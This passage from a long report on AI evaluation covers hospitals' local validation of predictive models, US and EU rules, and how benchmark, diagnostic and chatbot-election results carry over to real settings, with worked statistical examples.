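|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |
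| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Uses the leading record software | 90% | 80% | 64% |
| Uses other record software | 50% | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals test their predictive AI less than hospitals in systems do, but they also use fewer models. About 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy, compared with about 21% of hospitals in systems. Since nearly 70% of hospitals belong to a system, about two-thirds of the hospitals that used predictive AI without reporting this testing are in systems, and help aimed only at small independent hospitals would miss most of the group.

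The figures for systems may also be too favourable. The survey asks whether a hospital has evaluated its models "using data from your hospital or health system". A community hospital could answer yes because its system tested the model at a teaching hospital 50 miles away, which for the community hospital would be an external validation. In each year, for-profit hospitals reported the same rate for accuracy as for bias (85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024), which suggests that some chains gave one answer for all their sites. The survey also relies on self-reports from the roughly half of hospitals that responded, and "accuracy" could mean anything from a full validation to a quick check of sensitivity.

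Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models if they had built some of their own or had high profit margins, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that can build a model already have the staff and data to test one, but those that buy every model may lack both. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the researchers' other possible reasons for not testing: cost, underestimating the harm, a lack of financial incentives, and a belief that nobody requires it.

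### What the rules ask for

That belief is largely correct in the United States. The table compares four sets of rules and guidance.

| Rule or guidance | Who produces the evidence | Must it come from the site of use? | Must anyone state how source and target differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance (voluntary) | The hospital, with the vendor's help | It should, unless someone has tuned the tool on local data | No, but the hospital should ask which patients the developer tested it on |
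| US disclosure rule for health record software (ending) | The software developer | No | No, but the developer must describe the training data and the intended patients |
| US medical device regulation | The manufacturer | No | No, but the manufacturer must state the intended use |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The developer | No, but the data must suit the intended kind of setting | Partly, because the developer must identify relevant gaps in its data |

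### Guidance from the hospitals' accreditor

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies. This guidance comes closest to asking for local validation. It tells hospitals to ensure that algorithms are "appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data".

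Because of the "and/or" in this advice, a hospital could follow it by tuning a model and never testing the result. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation even for the version of Epic's sepsis model that hospitals can tune. They also note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them locally.

The guidance also tells hospitals to ask vendors, before buying a tool, how they tested it and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients. After buying it, hospitals should monitor the tool, and check it more often the more directly it affects decisions about patients. The vendor may supply the monitoring, which helps hospitals that have no data scientists but means that the company selling the tool also measures how well it works.

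None of this is compulsory. CHAI says hospitals can interpret the advice on local validation to suit their own circumstances. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification for responsible use of AI, as the trade magazine 24x7 reports, but that is voluntary too.

### The end of the federal disclosure rule

Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of certified health record software to give users a list of information about the predictive tools the software offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the list's 31 items, which include the intended patients, the training data, how the developer validated the tool and how well it performs. In a letter about the rule, the California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

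The list has entries for external validation and for accuracy on local data, but a developer can meet the requirement by stating that this information is not available. The rule therefore never required a test at a second hospital, though it did let buyers see when nobody had run one.

The federal health IT office (ONC) finalised a rule in October 2026 that drops the model card requirement. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ASTP/ONC) had proposed to "fully remove" the model card. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the office's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, instead of the proposed 34, but still eliminates the model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic,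 the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 27 December 2026, 60 days after publication, with some parts following on 1 January 2027. Developers can still publish the information, and hospitals can ask for it in their contracts.

Model cards are also useful to whoever decides which model to buy and how to test it, even if the office is right that few clinicians read them. To draw a selection diagram, or to list the likely differences, a hospital needs to know where the training data came from and how the developer defined a case. The change affects many hospitals, since 80% of those with predictive AI in 2024 used models from the developer of their record software. The American Hospital Association (2026) survey asks hospitals about the share of their AI tools for which they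 have information on training data, test results and intended use. If later surveys repeat the question, the answers could show whether hospitals have less of this information once the rule is gone.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI tools that count as medical devices, such as software that analyzes mammograms. Manufacturers have to show that a device is suitable for its intended use, but they don't have to test it at every hospital that buys it.

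The FDA also has a procedure for devices that change after approval. *From scanner to scalpel* explains that a manufacturer can file a "predetermined change control plan", which lists planned changes and describes how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them. With an approved plan, the manufacturer could, for example, retrain a model on images from new scanners without filing a new application for each update.

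These plans deal with changes to the product. A device can also become less accurate because the hospital changes, for example by buying a new scanner. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect such declines. The request doesn't oblige anyone to monitor a device. *From scanner to scalpel* says that many health systems leave key decisions about validation and oversight to individual organisations.

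### The European Union's AI Act

Of the four, only the EU's AI Act legally requires attention to the setting. Under Article 10, the data used to develop and test a high-risk system must take into account, as far as the system's intended purpose requires, the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the same article covers assumptions about what the data measure, which could matter for a sepsis model trained on billing codes.

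The duty falls on the developer, who also defines the intended purpose. A developer that describes the setting as "emergency departments in the EU" could probably comply with data from several such departments, even if none resembled a particular buyer's. The Act also requires hospitals to monitor a high-risk system while they use it and, where they control the input data, to make sure those data are relevant and representative enough for its purpose. But they don't have to measure its accuracy on their own patients before they start using it.

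As adopted in 2024, the Act set these requirements to take effect in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Anyone relying on Article 10 will need to check which dates are now in force.

Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to go further. They propose a "Validity Case", in which an institution states the claim it relies on, gives the evidence for it and explains where it stops applying. If the evidence falls short, the institution has to narrow the use, collect more evidence or withdraw the claim. For a sepsis alert, the hospital would have to explain why results from elsewhere should hold for its own patients. The proposal would also mean more work for the hospitals that do the least testing,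 unless someone else supplied most of the evidence.

### Shared testing for small hospitals

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposes that hospitals share the work of testing AI models through a network of laboratories. A laboratory with access to several hospitals' records could run a vendor's model on them and publish the results. A hospital with too few sepsis cases to test the model precisely could then use results based on thousands of cases.

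An obvious objection is that a central laboratory still tests AI away from the hospitals that will use it. If the laboratory's records come mostly from large teaching hospitals, its results may not hold at a 20-bed hospital that sends its blood samples away at night. Shah and Pencina, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked with Youssef on the paper that called for recurring local validation, so they almost certainly knew of this problem.

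A developer could reduce the problem by publishing separate results for different kinds of hospital. Suppose it tests an alert at four hospitals with equal numbers of sepsis cases. The alert catches 65% of cases at each of the three hospitals with a laboratory open all night, and 45% at the fourth, which has none. The average is 60%, but a small hospital without a night laboratory should plan on a figure closer to 45%. That figure comes from only one hospital, which may differ from the others in other ways too. The small hospital would still need to run the alert silently to check for large errors, but this takes fewer cases than a full validation.

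Registries collect reports from hospitals that already use a tool. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation, and mentions a registry that CHAI is planning. Confidentiality makes hospitals more willing to report, but it can also hide the details other hospitals most need. A report that an alert missed several sepsis cases is much more useful if it includes the hospital's definition of sepsis, its software version and how quickly its blood tests came back. A registry could publish those details without naming the hospital, although they might be enough to identify a very small one.

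The remaining option is to help small hospitals do their own testing. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build their capacity to use AI. With money for staff, a small hospital could record outcomes consistently, run a model in silent mode and compare the results with those from similar hospitals, though it would not have more patients to test the model on.

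## From benchmark scores to claims about use

A hospital that buys a sepsis alert knows what the software predicts and which patients it will monitor. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are harder to test because nobody can list everything people will ask of them. Users might want a contract checked, a lesson plan or advice about a rash. A transport formula weights the result for each kind of case by how common that kind is in the target setting, but for a chatbot the analyst often knows neither the kinds of case nor how common they are.

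The mix of requests can also change within weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week before mid-October, about 0.51% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Such a change matters if a model handles some requests better than others. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong answers to 5% of questions about registering to vote and 40% of questions about local candidates. The same chatbot would have an error rate of 12% on election questions if a fifth of them were about candidates and the rest about registration, and 26% if three-fifths were about candidates.

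The setting also includes the users, the instructions and the interface. Companies that build products on a model usually add their own instructions, and many connect it to a search engine or database. Users leave out details, misread answers or rephrase their questions. In a selection diagram, S nodes could point to any of these. A typical benchmark holds them fixed by giving the model complete questions and the same instructions each time, so its score applies to a setting few users share.

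### Why two supported steps may not form a chain

People who rely on a benchmark score usually reason in several steps. For example, they might argue that a model scores well on legal questions, so a product built on it should draft good memos, and since lawyers will check the drafts, the final memos should be reliable. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that such a conclusion can be wrong even when each step has good evidence, because the steps may not connect.

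To check the connections, Reynolds describes the start and end of each step with five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Two steps connect only if the end of one matches the start of the next in all five fields, or if separate evidence covers any mismatch.

In one of his examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches a database. Neither study covers drafts that leave out a decisive case. If 20% of drafts have this flaw, and the lawyers don't run their own search, 20% of the final memos are defective.

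Reynolds cites a similar case involving real products, a test of legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues (2025). Vendors had advertised such tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases. In the test, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

Steps can also meet and still give a wrong answer when someone combines them. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one. Then

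P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | d, B) P(d | B)

One study might measure how often systems with a given score produce defective drafts, P(D | B), and another might measure how often defects survive review, P(Z | D). But the formula uses P(Z | D, B), which is how often defects survive review when the system has that score. P(Z | D) can replace it if reviewers catch defects equally well whatever the system's score.

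Suppose a high-scoring and a low-scoring system draft the same number of memos, and 10% of the first system's drafts and 40% of the second's are defective. Reviewers catch 90% of all defects. If they catch 90% of each system's defects, 1% of the high-scoring system's final memos and 4% of the low-scoring system's will be defective. But if the high-scoring system's defects are missing cases, of which reviewers catch half, and the other system's are invented citations, which they always catch, the final rates are 5% and 0%. The high-scoring system then produces the worse memos, even though reviewers still catch 45 of every 50 defects, or 90%.

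### An audit of a legal research assistant

Reynolds applies this reasoning to an invented case, in what he calls a projectibility audit. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario is considering a product that searches their legal database and drafts one-page memos. The developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for the underlying model. The lawyers want to use the product, with line-by-line review, for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get. The audit splits the argument into seven steps:

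1. from the benchmark's questions to further questions of the same type
2. from benchmark questions to draft memos for the firm's own requests
3. from drafts to memos that a lawyer has reviewed
4. from ordinary searches to searches that return similar but irrelevant cases
5. from termination-clause requests to notice requests
6. from the current model and database to later versions
7. from the measured results to a decision about using the product

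The firm tests the product on 200 past requests of each kind, none of which were used to set it up. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. A memo is defective if a citation doesn't lead to a source, a cited passage doesn't support the point it is cited for, or a listed authority is missing.

The firm also sets its rule in advance. It will accept a use if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos are defective, and if no dead citation survives review. It will reject a use if it can be 95% confident that the rate is above 3%, or if a dead citation survives. These are the invented results:

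| Request and search | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final rate | Dead citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | 0 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | 0 | Unresolved |
| Notice, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | 2 | Defeated |
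| Notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | At least 8.41% | 3 | Defeated |

The evidence supports using the product for termination clauses, with review, until the model or database changes. The firm still has to weigh review time, confidentiality and its professional duties. Pooling the two kinds of request would have hidden the difference between them and led the firm to reject both uses, because with ordinary searches, 19 of 400 reviewed memos were defective and two dead citations remained.

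The test doesn't show step 2, that the benchmark was a good guide. The firm tested one product with one score, so it can't tell whether products with higher scores make fewer mistakes. To find out, it would have to test several products on the same set of requests. Reynolds calls this relation "replacement" because the firm's own evidence supports its decision without the benchmark. The benchmark may still be useful for choosing which products to test.

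The audit is broader than transportability theory because it covers descriptions, predictions and interpretations as well as effects, but it has no theorem about when a result carries over. For causal claims, Reynolds defers to the requirements of causal transportability, including selection diagrams, and warns that general evidence of robustness is not enough. For example, the firm's results could not show that the product reduces defects, because nobody measured defects in the memos that lawyers write without it.

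Reynolds acknowledges that someone can fill in every field of the audit and still rely on poor evidence, or narrow a failed claim until it passes. Nobody has yet compared decisions made with and without such an audit.

### Diagnosis on simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents propose and debate diagnoses. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

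*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes the test, which presents 304 of the journal's cases as step-by-step exercises. The physician or AI asks questions, orders medical tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while a separate language model releases the information they ask for.

A hospital might want to conclude that the system would diagnose its own patients better than its doctors do. That claim has to cross several gaps:

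- **Patients:** The journal's cases are unusually difficult, and someone eventually solved them. Many people in a waiting room have nothing serious, and others never get a definite diagnosis.
- **Information:** The language model answers from a written case. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves or don't know the answer.
- **Comparison:** The physicians were generalists. As the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, specialists or teams usually handle such complex cases, and the study did not include them.
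- **Outcome:** The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment in time.
- **Version:** Much of the improvement came from the underlying AI models, according to IT之家, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. A hospital that ran the system on another model could get different results.

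Who the system is compared with may matter more than the mix of patients. If accuracy on each set of cases stayed the same, any mix of the two sets would give the system an advantage of between 33 and 47 percentage points. But physicians without reference materials were right in 22% of the journal's cases, according to a Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). The system's advantage on those cases is therefore 47 points over doctors who may look things up and 61 points over doctors who may not. If a team of specialists could solve 75% of the cases, the system's advantage over them would be 8 points.

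Researchers have begun to collect evidence from settings closer to those where AI would be used. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes experiments by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the experiments used actual emergency department cases.

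Microsoft is starting a study with real patients at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV-ED, the database that supplied the emergency cases for its simulation. The study can test whether results from those records hold for live patients, but it can't show how the system would do at other hospitals.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* in The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six popular chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, the chatbots frequently gave incorrect information, and 48% of the time they failed to say which congressional district the address was in. For an address in Missouri, ChatGPT listed a US Senate race that was not on the ballot. The errors often came from inaccurate websites that appeared to have been produced with help from AI.

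A test can also differ from real use in its interface. Suppose testers send questions to a chatbot through a developer interface and find that 20% of its answers are wrong. The company objects that some safeguards work only on the website that voters use, so S points to the safeguards. The testers can check this by asking the same questions on the website, which measures the target directly. If about 20% of the answers are wrong there too, the missing safeguards probably don't explain the error rate.

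The chatbot could have the same error rate on both interfaces but get different questions wrong. Reynolds describes a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons of results with and without the text, the median change in the average score was less than one percentage point. Individual questions typically moved by nearly seven points, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Comparing the chatbot's answers question by question would show whether the safeguards fixed some errors and introduced others.

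A full voter guide is also only one kind of request. Anthropic found that most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested whether AI platforms direct voters to their state's official election website and found that they do so inconsistently under every condition. That test and the Post's measured different outcomes, so averaging their results would not give a meaningful error rate for election questions.

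### Correcting AI ratings for a different group of people

Developers often measure qualities such as helpfulness by asking people to rate a model's answers. These raters may differ from the people who will use the model, and some may skip upsetting material. A cheaper option is to have another language model judge the answers while playing the part of, say, a 60-year-old woman, but such ratings can be a poor guide to what real people think. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, combine the two kinds of rating to estimate what a target group would say. The method needs three inputs:

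- human ratings from the source, with the raters' characteristics, the content and a record of who did not finish
- content and rater characteristics from the target, without ratings
- AI ratings for both, with the AI playing each rater

The estimator has the same form as the doubly robust one for treatment effects:

θ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ μ̂(wᵢ, ŷᵢ) + (1/n) Σⱼ α̂ⱼ [yⱼ − μ̂(wⱼ, ŷⱼ)]

Here w stands for the rater's characteristics and the content, y for the human rating and ŷ for the AI rating. The model μ̂ predicts the human rating from w and ŷ. The first sum covers the m cases from the target, and the second covers the n cases from the source. The weight α̂ is how common a case is in the target relative to the source, divided by the chance that the rater completes the rating. It is zero for incomplete ratings.

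Suppose 80% of the people asked to rate a chatbot are under 50, but only half its users are. Younger people rate it 75 out of 100 and older people 55, and half of the older raters drop out. The plain average of the completed ratings is about 73. Suppose also that μ̂ predicts 70 for everyone. Younger raters get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and older raters who finish get (0.5/0.2)/0.5 = 5. The correction is 0.8 × 0.625 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 × 15 = −5. Adding it to 70 gives 65, the true average among users.

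The method assumes that people's recorded characteristics overlap between the two settings, and that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content similarly in both. It also assumes that dropping out depends only on what the researchers recorded. If these assumptions hold and there is enough data, the margin of error is right as long as either the prediction model or the weights are good enough.

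Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with differences they had introduced. One was fully simulated, another had 1,000 real conversations rated by GPT-5 instead of humans, and the third had 300 conversations rated by humans. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true average for the target.

| Method | Fully simulated | GPT-5 as the "human" | Real human ratings |
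|---|---|---|---|
| AI ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, which combines both but ignores differences in sampling | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The new method did much better than the others, but its intervals were still too narrow with real human ratings. On the two sets of conversations, the intervals were reliable when the AI ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the real human ratings, although several real AI judges did about as well as simulated judges with a correlation of 0.6.

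The researchers varied the raters, the conversations, the dropout rate and the quality of the AI ratings, but not how a given kind of person judges a given answer. So their results can't show whether, for example, a paid rater and a worried patient of the same age would find the same answer helpful.

### Whether open-ended conversation has a target distribution

This method also needs a sample of content from the target. A company whose chatbot tracks parcels can sample its logs. But for a general chatbot, a critic can object that there is no justified distribution of conversations to sample from.

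Logs from an old model are not a sample of conversations with a new one, partly because each user message after the first responds to what the model has just written. People also change what they ask as they learn what a model does well.

Someone also has to decide how much each conversation should count. In its October analysis of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic found that about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke Anthropic's election rules. At those rates, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 conversations of the first kind and 5 of the second, too few to have much effect on an average. Counting users instead of conversations, or giving more weight to requests that could do serious harm, would produce a different average. The right choice depends on what the evaluation is for, so it can't be determined from the logs alone.

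The objection is convincing against a claim such as "this model's answers are 90% accurate", because the percentage doesn't refer to any definite population. It is weaker against narrow claims. The Ontario firm, for example, wrote a rule for which requests counted, then tested the product on requests that met it. A developer can also avoid choosing a distribution by reporting results for each kind of request separately. In the example at the start of this section, the chatbot's error rate is between 5% and 40% for any mix of registration and candidate questions. That range may be too wide to be useful, and it covers only the kinds of request that someone thought to test.

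### A form for stating an AI claim

A claim about an AI tool is easier to check if it includes the source, the target and the assumptions that connect them. The form below has eight fields for this information, with example entries in the last column for the invented hospital alert, whose estimated benefit fell by about half at a hospital with fewer free nurses.

| Field | What to write | Hospital alert |
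|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The measure, the comparison and the estimate | 1.55 fewer deaths per 100 patients with the alert than without it |
| Source | Where, when and with which version researchers got the result | A randomized trial at a hospital with a free nurse on 80% of wards; model version and alert threshold recorded |
| Target | Where, when and with which version someone wants to use it | This hospital's wards for the next 12 months, with a free nurse on 30% of them; same version and threshold |
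| Suspected differences | Every mechanism that may differ (the S nodes) | Nurse cover, and possibly the speed of the pharmacy |
| Assumed samenesses | What has to be the same for the estimate to hold | With the same nurse cover, death rates with and without the alert match the trial's. The alert does not reduce nurse cover. |
| Target data needed | What to measure before relying on the estimate | Staffing records, pharmacy delivery times, and current death rates with and without a free nurse |
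| Local check | A test that could prove the claim wrong | A silent run, then a pilot on some wards. Withdraw the estimate if nurse cover falls or treatment starts no sooner. |
| Expiry date | When the claim lapses unless someone renews it | After 12 months, or sooner if the model, threshold, staffing or laboratory changes |

The estimate of 1.55 accounts for nurse cover but not for the pharmacy. If delivery times are longer than at the trial hospital, the estimate no longer follows from the formula, and the new hospital has to wait for the pilot.

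This form combines selection diagrams, the transport formula, proposals for local validation, and Reynolds's audit, which has its own 13-field record and lists the events that should reopen a claim. It also resembles the Validity Case that Mukundan and colleagues propose. No standards body has adopted the form, and nobody has tested whether hospitals that fill in such a form make better decisions.

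Researchers who publish clinical prediction models already have a reporting checklist, TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its 27 items address some of the same issues.

| Field in the form | What TRIPOD+AI asks for |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Measures of the model's performance, with confidence intervals |
| Source | Data sources, dates, type of institution, eligibility and treatments |
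| Target | The intended purpose, patients and users, but no particular site |
| Suspected differences | Differences between the development and evaluation data, but not between those data and a future site |
| Assumed samenesses | Nothing specific |
| Target data needed | How users should handle poor or missing inputs |
| Local check | Next steps for research on whether the model generalises |
| Expiry date | Any updating of the model during the study, but no date |

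The checklist has these gaps because it is meant for reporting a finished study. Its users can't know which hospitals will later adopt the model, so each hospital has to supply what is missing.

TRIPOD+AI also covers predictions, not effects. For trials of AI in medicine, researchers can use CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the added items cover matters such as the algorithm's version, its training data and the policy for updating it. A claim that an alert both predicts sepsis and saves lives would therefore need evidence about its predictions and its effects. Neither checklist requires researchers to describe the hospital that wants to use the alert next.
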